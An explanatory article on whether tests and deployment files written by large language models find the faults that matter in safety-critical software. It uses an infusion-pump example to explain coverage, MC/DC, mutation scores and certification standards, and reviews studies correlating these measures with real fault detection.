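# AI-generated tests and deployment specifications for safety-critical software: do they catch the faults that matter?

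## What a test has to do in safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that flies aircraft, applies the brakes in cars or doses drugs in hospitals. Before it goes into service, its developers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation*, a review by Wang, Suleiman and Alibasa (2025), cites repeated estimates that testing takes more than half of all development effort. Researchers have been building tools to write tests automatically since the 1990s, and developers now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A single model can write the program, its tests and the configuration files that determine where and how the program runs.

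Whether AI-generated tests and deployment specifications protect people depends on which faults they find or prevent. A fault is a defect in code or configuration that can make the system behave wrongly. Many faults only annoy users, but a few can kill. A large test suite can pass on every run and execute every line of the program, yet still miss a fault that can kill.

### Input, execution and oracle

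A test runs the program on an input that puts it in a particular situation, then uses an oracle to decide whether the result is right. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line of test code that checks a condition such as "the motor must now be off".

Take an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. Suppose that the pump may run if the door is closed and either the rate is in range or a clinician overrides the limit. In code the rule takes three lines:

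```
motor = OFF
if door_closed and (rate_in_range or override):
    motor = ON
```

One test for this code opens the door, sets a rate within range, leaves the override unchanged, runs the code and asserts that the motor is off.

Suppose the programmer typed `or` in place of `and`. With the door open and the rate in range, the faulty program starts the motor when it should leave it off. This input triggers the fault, but the oracle determines whether the test detects it. A test that asserts that the motor is off fails, which alerts the developer. A test that asserts only that the program did not crash passes. So does a test whose expected result someone recorded by running the faulty program, because it asserts that the motor is on.

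Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, put the distinction in symbols. Let *p* be the correct program, *f* a faulty version of it and *t* a test:

```
triggered(f, t)  ⇔  output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t)
detected(f, t)   ⇔  triggered(f, t)  and  output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)
```

A suite triggers a fault if at least one of its tests does, and the same holds for detection. Its trigger rate is the share of all faults in a collection that it triggers, and its detection rate is the share that it detects. The detection rate can never exceed the trigger rate and equals it when every oracle is right, but it can be much lower. Hamidi and colleagues had five language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini) generate both code and tests. The suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average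 but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers kept only the hardest fault for each programming task, so the rates would be higher on an ordinary mix of faults.

An oracle can also fail a correct program. A failing test therefore means that either the program or the test is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

The definitions depend on a correct program *p*. Researchers have one because their benchmarks include reference solutions, but developers are still trying to write one, so they need another source for their oracles. Much of the dispute over AI-generated tests is about that source.

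### Coverage and mutation score

Nobody can count the faults a test suite has missed, so engineers use indirect measures. One is coverage, the share of a given kind of code element, such as statements or branches, that the tests execute.

Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute. A single test of the pump, with the door closed, the rate in range and no override, executes all three lines and achieves 100% coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues from NASA, the aviation industry and the US aviation regulator, quotes an earlier assessment that this measure is "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

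Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, requires each decision in the code to come out both true and false. For the pump, a second test with the door open gives the false outcome. Neither test uses the override, so both would still pass if a programmer deleted `or override` from the code.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that hole. A condition is a single true-or-false item such as `door_closed`, and a decision is the whole expression that the conditions make up. MC/DC adds to branch coverage the demand that the tests show each condition changing the outcome of its decision on its own. Write each test as three letters, T or F, for door closed, rate in range and override, in that order. Four tests are enough:

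| Test | Door closed | Rate in range | Override | Pump runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | yes | yes | no | yes |
| FTF | no | yes | no | no |
| TFF | yes | no | no | no |
| TFT | yes | no | yes | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in the door and give different outcomes, so this pair shows that the door can change the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for the rate, and TFF and TFT for the override.

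Lee (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, gives the exact rule for such a pair. Tests *x* and *y* isolate condition *i* of a decision *F* when:

```
x_i ≠ y_i
F(x) ≠ F(y)
x_j = y_j   for every other condition j
```

This is the strict form, unique-cause MC/DC. A looser form, masking MC/DC, drops the third line, so other conditions can also change, as long as flipping condition *i* alone would change the outcome in each of the two tests.

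MC/DC requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs when a decision has many of them. A decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC can take as few as *n* + 1 tests. For the pump the saving is small, four tests instead of eight. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of just over 20,000 Boolean expressions in five avionics units, two of which had 36 conditions or more. With 36 independent conditions, trying every combination would take nearly 69 billion tests, while MC/DC could take as few as 37. Most of the expressions, 16,491, had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage.

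Mutation score instead measures how well a suite detects small artificial faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one such fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite kills a copy, or mutant, if at least one test produces a different result on it than on the original. The score is the share of mutants killed, excluding any that behave exactly like the original on every input.

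The suite has full MC/DC and a mutation score of five out of six on these mutants of the pump's decision. Test FTF kills the mutant that turns `and` into `or`, and TTF kills the one that turns `or` into `and`. Three more mutants each delete one condition. FTF kills the one without the door condition, TTF the one without the rate condition, and TFT the one without the override condition. The sixth mutant replaces `or` with an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. It gives the right answer on all four tests and fails only on TTT, where the clinician presses the override at a rate that was already in range and the pump does not run. According to *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021), earlier research had already established that even complete MC/DC does not guarantee the absence of faults.

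Mutation testing uses the original program as its reference. If the original is wrong, a high score shows that the tests detect changes to a wrong program.

### A missing condition leaves nothing to cover

Suppose the requirement also had a clause forbidding the pump to run with air in the line, because a large bubble in the bloodstream can kill. The programmer overlooked this clause, and the code is still the three lines above. The four tests run on a bench with no air in the line, so the program meets the full requirement in each test and all four pass. Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC are all 100%. Mutation testing does not help either, because it alters existing code and there is no air check to alter.

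Only an input with air in the line can trigger this fault, and nothing in the three lines of code suggests such an input. If the programmer had written the air check, the decision would have had four conditions, and MC/DC would have required a fifth test, with air in the line, the door closed, the rate in range and no override. That test exposes the fault, but MC/DC requires it only when the air check is already in the code, so the fault is absent.

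Someone who works from the requirement would naturally write the fifth test, expect the motor to stay off, and find the fault when it turns on. The code gives no reason to test for air, so someone working from it would include a bubble in an input only by luck. If they then ran the program to get the expected result, that result would be "motor on", and the test would pass despite triggering the fault.

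Aviation engineers knew about the problems with writing tests from source code long before language models. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an official clarification of the aviation rules, which says that such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and that the people who write them have a natural tendency to take the code's actual output as the expected one. According to the clarification, this tendency cannot arise when testers derive the expected outputs by analyzing the requirements.

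### Where the expected result comes from

Discussions of generated tests often blur two distinctions. The first concerns when a test should fail, and the second concerns what its author had in view.

A regression test passes on today's code and should fail if a later change breaks something, while a fault-revealing test should fail now because the code is already wrong. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, a paper from research at Meta, call these hardening and catching tests. They explain that automated tools have mostly produced hardening tests because a tool needs an oracle, and the easiest one to obtain is the program's present behaviour, with any change to it assumed to be a mistake. They call the result the "Regression Only Trap". If every test must pass on the current version, no test can catch a fault in that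 version, whether the fault arrived with the latest change or has been there for years.

A common way to clean up machine-written tests is to keep those that compile and pass, and discard the rest. ACH, Meta's generator of hardening tests, offers only tests that pass consistently. This is sensible for guarding against future changes, but the same filter applied to the pump's tests would discard the air test, which fails on the current code, and keep the other four.

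Most attempts to generate tests that catch faults find nothing, because most changes to a program contain no fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that these attempts still produce many hardening tests, so the effort is not all wasted. But attempts to generate hardening tests rarely produce ones that catch faults. Fault-revealing tests are therefore harder to generate, and a team that sets out only to harden its code is unlikely to find many existing faults.

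The second distinction is between code-derived tests, whose author could see the implementation, and specification-derived tests, whose author worked from the requirement or task description without seeing the implementation. This distinction does not match the first exactly. A specification-derived test that passes on correct code then serves as a regression test. A code-derived test can reveal a fault if the program crashes, since a crash is nearly always wrong whatever the requirement. The distinction is also less clear for language models than for older tools, because a model that receives only the code also receives its names and comments, which can state part of the requirement, as the function name `start_if_line_clear` does.

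Tests derived from a specification are only as good as the specification. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a drone project. The team wrote the software's requirements in Alloy, a formal language, and used a program to search for situations in which the requirements were met but something dangerous still happened. The search found that the system could identify another aircraft as a collision threat without starting a manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre must begin, and another did not specify how to choose among several threats. A tester who worked faithfully from these requirements might never have written a test for this fault, because the requirements did not specify the correct result. The team rewrote both requirements and added two more, after which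 the search found no further counterexamples.

### What three standards ask of testing

Aircraft, car and medical software have different standards. All three standards call for more verification of software that can do more harm, but they differ in how far they prescribe coverage.

DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, sorts software into levels by the worst effect of a failure. *DesCert* (2022) lists these effects as catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and none (E). According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), engineers derive tests from the requirements, without using the internal structure of the code, and check that the tests cover every requirement. They measure which parts of the code the tests executed only after this check.

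If tests never reach some of the code, the engineers may have forgotten a test or left a requirement out of the document. The code may also do something that nobody asked for, which is itself a danger in an aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that engineers should respond to a coverage gap by finding its cause, and that any further tests should again come from requirements. AI tools that read a coverage report and write tests to execute the uncovered lines raise the coverage figure but hide the gap that engineers should investigate.

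For cars the standard is ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D. Its coverage measures are either "recommended" or "highly recommended". According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the wording to machine learning, the underlying requirement is that the developer determ ​ine how well the tests cover the requirements, measure structural coverage and, if that coverage is insufficient, either specify more tests or give a rationale. According to the summary in *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), the standard highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B and branch coverage from B upwards. It only recommends statement coverage at C and D, but full branch coverage includes statement coverage. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) adds that MC/DC is highly recommended at ASIL D.

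*Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* explains the three classes that IEC 62304 defines for medical device software. Software is class A if its errors cannot create a hazardous situation or if other risk controls keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is class B if it could cause a non-serious injury and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Pump software that can deliver a fatal dose is class C if nothing outside the software would stop it. According to an overview by the toolmaker MathWorks, requirements analysis and system testing apply to all three classes, and unit verification and integration testing apply to B and C.

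| Standard | Level | Coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | A (catastrophic) | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| | B (hazardous) | Statement and decision |
| | C (major) | Statement |
| | D (minor) | None; tests must still cover the high-level requirements |
| | E (no effect) | None |
| ISO 26262, unit tests | ASIL A | Statement highly recommended |
| | ASIL B | Statement and branch highly recommended |
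| | ASIL C | Branch highly recommended |
| | ASIL D | Branch and MC/DC highly recommended |
| IEC 62304 | A, B and C | No fixed measure or percentage |

Published summaries disagree on two of these entries. The first is which levels of aviation software require MC/DC. NASA's *SWE-219*, a page of the agency's software handbook, lists it for levels A or B. Hayhurst and colleagues, who go through the objectives of the earlier DO-178B one by one, list it for level A only, and *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) confirms that DO-178C requires decision coverage at level B. NASA is stricter with its own projects and requires 100% MC/DC of every safety-critical component.

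The second is the medical entry. IEC 62304 does not mandate MC/DC, although Lee lists it among the standards that do. According to Hitex's *Software unit verification in IEC 62304*, the standard requires manufacturers to verify software units but does not explain exactly how, and it gives only a few examples of acceptance criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. US guidance, the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, ties the extent of validation to the software's complexity and safety risk. The medical classes may also change. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to merge classes B and C into one of two new levels, but the new edition was still a draft as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

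### The faults that matter

In safety-critical software, the faults that matter are those that can lead to a hazard, a situation in which someone may be harmed. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the text of IEC 62304, includes indirect links to hazards, such as software giving misleading information that leads a clinician to administer the wrong treatment. A spelling mistake on a drug pump's display is a fault, but a misplaced decimal point there matters more because it can mean ten times the dose.

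Such faults often appear only under conditions that are rare in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, no code handled the resulting error, and the rocket destroyed itself, an uninsured loss of about $500 million. A test with a typical value would have passed, so to find the fault, a tester had to realize that the conversion could fail and try an unusual value.

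Timing is another such place. If the pump evaluates its rule only when a nurse presses start, all four tests pass, but the motor keeps turning when somebody opens the door a minute later. To catch this, a test has to open the door during the run, and its oracle has to check both whether the motor stops and how long it takes. The toolmaker LDRA lists the proper sequence of events, fault handling, memory management and the initialisation of variables among the acceptance criteria for medical software units. In its handbook, NASA similarly advises small teams to concentrate on sensor inputs, on interlocks such as a motor that cannot engage while a door is open, and on the logic that moves the system to a safe state after an error.

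The faults that matter also include omitted requirements, as the air bubble example shows, and configuration faults, in which correct code runs with the wrong settings or in an environment its developers did not anticipate. NASA's handbook warns that reusing software in a new system without revalidating it has led to accidents.

A test suite that finds 60 faults out of 100, including the air-bubble fault, is better than one that finds 95 but misses that fault. Few experiments on generated tests record which faults could hurt someone. Hamidi and colleagues drew their faults from four general programming benchmarks whose tasks have no hazard analysis, so applying their detection rates to a pump requires judgement.

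### Deployment specifications

A deployment specification is a machine-readable file that lays down which software runs where, with what resources, connections, permissions and settings. Engineers who run software on clusters of servers write such files every day, and language models now write them too. For the pump, a shortened version might look like this:

```
software: pump-controller 4.2.1
runs_on: bedside-pump
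memory_limit: 64 MB
connects_to: [door-sensor, air-sensor]
permissions: [motor-control]
settings:
  max_rate_ml_per_hour: 250
  air_sensor_timeout_ms: 200
```

If someone changes 250 to 2500, the file is still valid. Every program that reads it will accept it, and the pump will treat a tenfold overdose as a rate in range. The four MC/DC tests will still pass, because they set `rate_in_range` to true or false directly and never read the file. If the line `connects_to` loses its second entry, the controller gets no signal from the air sensor. What it does then depends on whether its programmers made it treat a missing signal as "no air" or as a reason to stop. A memory limit that is too low may cause a failure only after hours of infusion, when the controller runs out of memory and crashes.

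According to the introduction to IEC 62304, many incidents in the field relate to the service or maintenance of medical devices, including inappropriate software updates and upgrades, so the standard treats maintenance as equally important as development. An update often leaves most of the code alone and changes the version, the settings or the machine it runs on. A deployment specification sets these, and code coverage does not measure them. To check the 250, someone has to compare it with the limit that the pump's requirements set for that drug and ward, and the file does not contain that limit.

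## Do coverage and mutation scores predict whether generated tests find bugs?

Researchers who evaluate AI test generators usually report how many tests compile and pass and how much of the code they execute, but seldom how many real faults they find. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, reviewed 16 evaluations of language models as test writers. Four measured the detection of real faults, five reported mutation scores, and only one considered what happens when the code that the model reads is already faulty. Readers of the evaluations that did not measure the detection of real faults have to assume that a suite with higher coverage or a higher mutation score finds more of them.

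### The earlier dispute about suite size

Software engineers argued about whether coverage and mutation scores predict fault detection long before language models wrote tests. Their evidence is mostly correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1. A coefficient near 1 means suites with higher coverage almost always detect more faults, and a coefficient near 0 means coverage is almost no help in predicting detection. On a common scale, values below 0.4 are weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

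Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the developer-written tests of five large Java programs. There were 1,000 suites of each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a program had that many. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation was strong, between 0.79 and 0.95. But a bigger suite executes more code and kills more mutants, so size alone could produce that result. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size.

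Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a warning, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They also suggested that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may add expense without adding quality. Their data do not really support that last point. The strictest measure they used was modified condition coverage, which demands every combination of the conditions in a decision (eight tests for the infusion pump, where MC/DC needs four). Their random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, the only range in which some earlier studies had found a relationship with effectiveness. They acknowledge that they may have missed such a relationship, and reply that most developers never reach those levels. That reply does not apply to developers of the most critical aircraft software, who are required to reach them.

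Inozemtseva and Holmes counted mutants rather than real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes it, which gave 480 pairs of suites. Adding the fault-exposing test raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs but raised statement coverage in only 46%. In the other 54%, the added test executed only statements that the suite already covered.

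For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also killed at least one extra mutant. Representing another 10% or so would require stronger or new kinds of mutant. For the remaining 17%, Just and colleagues could not think of an obvious kind of mutant that would behave like the fault.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) re-examined the effect of suite size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 real Java faults and 68 real C faults, and drew samples of 10,000 test suites for each fault. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites varied in size, and about 0.05 to 0.20 when size was held constant. Even so, among suites of equal size, the tenth with the highest mutation scores detected faults more often than suites picked at random. The average improvement was 11% for the Java faults and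 46% for the C faults, counting only the faults where the difference was statistically significant. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, and the rest added noise to the score.

A weak correlation and a useful measure look contradictory. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, showed that much of the contradiction comes from the statistics. A suite either detects a given fault or misses it, and a correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score cannot reach 1. Suppose that a pool holds *N* tests, that *K* of them detect the fault, and that a researcher draws *n* at random. The probability *p* that the drawn suite detects the fault, and the highest correlation that can then appear, are:

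```
p     = 1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π · p · (1−p))
```

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The formula assumes normally distributed scores. The ceiling is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

One fault in the Closure compiler has a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect it. A suite made from a random tenth of the pool has a 0.91 probability of including at least one of the 23. At that probability, the correlation between a suite's score and whether it detects the fault can't exceed 0.56, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. Fixing suite size pushes the detection probability of many faults towards 0 or 1, which lowers the correlations regardless of how well the score predicts detection.

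Chen and colleagues also objected that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random. They simulated a more realistic process, in which a developer adds one test at a time and keeps it only if it executes new code or kills a new mutant. Both ways of choosing tests found faults better than random suites of the same size. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until there was nothing left to cover, and the best strategy was to satisfy coverage first and then use mutants.

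### Models that cover more branches also detect more faults

The tests in these studies came from developers or from older tools. Language models usually read the code and then write both the input and the expected result, so the earlier findings might not apply to their tests. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on tests from 11 models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-3 and Grok-4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two Qwen3 models. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 13 settings in total. All 11 models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

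The faults came from Defects4J, a public collection that grew out of work by Just and colleagues. It pairs each faulty version of a program with the version in which developers fixed the fault. Zhao and colleagues selected 318 faulty methods (functions within a Java class) from 17 projects. They gave each model the method's code and parts of the surrounding class and asked for tests, once with the faulty version and once with the fixed version. They collected 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. The prompts contained no requirements, so these are code-derived tests.

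A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. Because the tests were generated from the fixed version, the experiment imitates regression testing, with the known fault standing in for a later change.

Zhao and colleagues calculated each correlation in three ways. For the pooled view they repeatedly drew 100 methods with their suites, mixing suites from all the models, and checked whether draws with higher coverage also detected more faults. For the view within one model they did the same with suites from a single model. For the view between models they reduced each of the 13 settings to one point, with its overall coverage and the share of faults it detected. The results for correct input code were:

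| Measure | Pooled | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | typically below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | typically below 0.2 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | typically below 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | weak | 0.863 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | weak | 0.493 |

The raw mutation score is the share of all the method's mutants that the suite kills. The normalized score counts only the mutants in code that the suite executes, so it measures how thoroughly the suite checks that code. The normalized score's correlation between models, 0.493, is not statistically significant.

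Across models, branch coverage and the raw mutation score closely track real-fault detection. Suite size does not explain this. When Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to 10 tests, the figure for branch coverage was 0.858; it was 0.855 with 5 tests and 0.679 with 3. Models that wrote more tests did not detect significantly more faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest that size matters less here because the model's output determines how many tests each method gets, whereas researchers in the earlier studies drew a set number from a pool for the whole project.

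Within one model the relationship almost disappears, with a correlation below 0.2. Each draw is a random sample of methods, so the low correlation in effect means that a model's tests were little more likely to catch faults in the methods they covered well than in the others. The ceiling that Chen and colleagues described applies here too, because a suite either catches a method's fault or misses it, but the correlation is low even against that ceiling of 0.58.

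The most likely explanation for the difference is that a more capable model writes better assertions as well as inputs that reach more branches. Coverage would then reflect the model's skill rather than cause its tests to find faults. If so, a team that keeps asking the same model for more tests until coverage hits a target may not catch many more faults. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, because they compared suites for different methods rather than weaker and stronger suites for the same method.

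The strong result, a correlation of 0.861, also rests on 13 points, so its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. Even that range assumes the points are independent, although two of the models appear twice. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that so few points make the result sensitive to outliers. They rely on the pattern persisting when they fixed the size of the suites, which is some reassurance, but those points came from the same 13 settings.

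The correlation also depends on how one adds up coverage. Suppose tests cover both branches of a 2-branch method and 49 branches of a 98-branch method. The average coverage per method is 75%, but the total is 51 branches out of 100, or 51%. The 0.861 correlation is for the average. For the total, the correlation between branch coverage and detection was 0.542, which just misses statistical significance, and with suites of a fixed size it was between 0.18 and 0.35. A single coverage percentage for a whole project is normally a total, so a team would have to calculate the per-method average separately to get the measure for which the study has the strongest evidence.

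Modified condition coverage is stricter than statement or branch coverage, but it predicted fault detection no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes had found that the three measures were strongly correlated, and had advised developers to use whichever took the least effort. For model-written tests, the correlation between statement coverage and modified condition coverage was only 0.319 over totals. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to report modified condition coverage as well, and point to the use of a close relative, MC/DC, in aviation. But modified condition coverage can differ from statement coverage without being better at predicting fault detection. Its correlation with detection was 0.573, slightly below that of statement coverage.

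### When the code is already wrong

All of these correlations were measured on tests that models wrote from correct code, but a team testing new software does not know whether its code is correct. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the faulty versions as input and measured coverage on the faulty code. The correlation between coverage and detection was weak in every view, including the one between models. A model that reads faulty code often writes tests that assert the faulty behaviour as if it were intended, and increasing coverage does not correct those assertions.

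The researchers could not calculate a correlation for mutation scores. A mutation tool checks whether tests that pass on the original program fail on a mutant, so every test has to pass on the original first. The air test fails on the pump code without the air check, so the team would have to remove the only test that finds the fault, and the remaining suite might still get an excellent score.

Hamidi and colleagues studied this situation at a larger scale, using faults made by language models. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for the benchmark tasks. Half the prompts were the original task descriptions, and half were versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. Comparing each program with the benchmark's reference solution showed that 73,785 were faulty.

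Many of these faults were easy to trigger. About 16% of them showed up in more than 99% of the tests. The researchers gave each fault a difficulty score, the share of tests that do not trigger it:

```
difficulty(f, T) = 1 − (tests in T that trigger f) / (all tests in T)
```

They discarded every fault that scored below 0.75, so at most a quarter of the tests triggered each remaining fault. They then kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

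A simple prompting tool that did not aim for coverage supplied roughly 10 model-written tests per fault. From this pool, the researchers built suites as a tester might, picking tests at random, keeping each one that raised the suite's statement coverage, and stopping when the suite covered as much as the whole pool. They did the same for branch coverage and mutation score, building 100 suites per fault for each measure. Each suite therefore scores as high on its measure as the available tests allow, which may be less than 100%.

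The rates below are averages over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the detection rate after the researchers replaced the original assertions with new ones based on the task description.

| Suites selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected with new assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
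| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% | about 8% |

The choice of measure made little difference. Suites selected for mutation score did best on one benchmark, suites selected for branch coverage did best on another, and most of the gaps were small. The measures also did little to help decide which tests a person should look at first. When the number of tests was limited, choosing them by coverage or mutation score was only slightly better than choosing at random, and on the smallest benchmark it was no better.

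The gap between triggering and detection is far larger than any difference between the measures. The suites detected about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. For the rest, the inputs made the program go wrong but the assertions still passed. In the most extreme case, GPT-5-Mini on BigCodeBench (a benchmark of tasks that use common software libraries), suites selected for branch coverage triggered 81% of the faults and detected 0.7%.

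Selecting hard faults lowers both rates. But the selection depended only on how many tests triggered a fault, so it cannot easily explain why the tests so rarely detected the faults they triggered.

To try to close this gap, the researchers took the tests that triggered a fault, removed their assertions, and gave a model the remaining input and the task description, but not the faulty program. The model wrote a new assertion for the expected result and had up to five attempts to repair the test if it crashed. For the suites selected for mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The best case was again GPT-5-Mini on BigCodeBench, which rose from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not improve in two of the 20 combinations, staying at zero in one and falling from 2.7% to zero in the other.

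This improvement is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers needed the correct program to find the tests that triggered a fault. A developer without a correct program would have to rewrite every assertion, including those that were right. Second, suites selected for statement or branch coverage did not improve at all. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the procedure changed only the assertions, not the inputs, but that was also true of the suites that did improve, and suites selected for branch coverage had triggered more faults to begin with. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 6.6-point improvement is better evidence that the assertions limited how many faults the tests detected than that selecting tests by mutation score solves that problem.

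### What a 95% coverage figure is worth

Suppose a supplier delivers the pump's controller with a test suite that a language model wrote. All the tests pass, and the report gives 95% branch coverage. A safety engineer has to decide how strongly that coverage suggests the tests would find bugs.

If the controller has 2,000 branches, 95% coverage means the tests never took 100 of them and cannot trigger a fault that appears only there. Those branches could be formatting options for the display or the code that stops the motor when the air sensor fails. The percentage does not show which, so the engineer needs a list of them. The aviation rules also require an explanation for each gap.

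For the other 95%, the figure does not show that any test would have failed if the result had been wrong. In the pairs of suites that Just and colleagues compared, more than half of the tests that exposed a real fault added no statement coverage. A suite can run all the code around a fault and still need another input or a better assertion to reveal it.

Whether 95% coverage is better evidence than 90% depends on which models wrote the two suites and whether the code was correct when they read it, neither of which the coverage figure shows. If different models wrote the suites and the code was correct, the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the suite with higher coverage will probably catch more of the faults that later changes introduce. That could help a manufacturer choose a test generator for a mature product with a long record of safe use. If the same model wrote both suites,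 the difference means little. If the code is new and may already contain the fault, the coverage figure is almost no evidence of whether the suite detects it.

The figure also doesn't account for requirements that nobody implemented, such as the pump's missing air check, or distinguish between faults by how much harm they could do. Zhao and colleagues counted a fault in a charting library the same as any other, and neither they nor Hamidi and colleagues measured MC/DC or tested embedded software. There is no comparable correlation to show whether achieving full MC/DC on a flight controller predicts how well a test suite finds faults.

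A manufacturer with a record of past faults can measure fault detection directly instead of using a proxy, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for research. It would give the test generator each program as it stood before the fix, run the generated tests on the faulty and fixed versions, and count the faults for which some test fails before the fix and passes after it. It could separately count the faults that might have injured a patient. The manufacturer's own fault records have an advantage over a public collection such as Defects4J, because the models may have seen that collection's developer-written tests in training.

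## Which inputs, paths and results generated tests leave unchecked

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for missing checks in tests that four language models wrote for Java functions, by automatically recording what each test does check. The tests mostly used ordinary inputs and rarely checked error handling, although their assertions about ordinary results were fairly strong.

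### Three measures of what a test checks

Shi and colleagues score a test's inputs, the paths it takes through the code and its assertions separately. Their measures are easiest to follow on an example, here a Java function that decides whether the infusion pump may run:

```
boolean mayRun(Reading air, int rate) {
    boolean ok = rate <= 250;
    try {
        if (air.bubbleSize() > 50) ok = false;
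    } catch (SensorException e) {
        ok = false;
    }
    return ok;
}
```

If the air sensor fails, it throws an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution, and the catch block then forbids the pump to run. Suppose a model writes two tests that both pass, each using a reading that contains no bubble. One sets the rate to 249 and asserts that the pump may run, and the other sets it to 251 and asserts that the pump may not run.

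Boundary-value adequacy measures the share of unusual input values that the tests supply. Those values depend on each parameter's type and any fixed values the code compares it with. `air` is an object, so its one unusual value is null, meaning absent. `rate` is a number that the code compares with 250, so it has five: zero, a negative number, and values below, at and above 250. The two tests supply two of the five values for `rate` and never supply null for `air`, so the score is the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.2. A null `air` would crash this function, because the catch block handles only sensor exceptions.

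Control-flow adequacy measures whether the tests fail when part of the decision logic stops working. For each `if`, Shi and colleagues make one mutant whose condition is always true and one whose condition is always false, and give half a point for each mutant the tests detect. They also empty each catch block and give one point if the tests detect the change. In the example, the test at 249 fails if the condition is always true. If it is always false, the pump doesn't respond to bubbles, but both tests still pass. Both also pass with an empty catch block, which would let the pump run with a broken air sensor. The `if` scores 0.5 and the catch block scores 0, so the overall score is their average, 0.25.

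Oracle strength measures whether the assertions would detect a different result. Shi and colleagues change the value that a function returns, or the type of exception it throws, and check whether an assertion fails. Flipping the returned value makes both pump tests fail, so their oracle strength is 1. The score counts only results that the tests reach, so a suite can score 1 without simulating a sensor failure.

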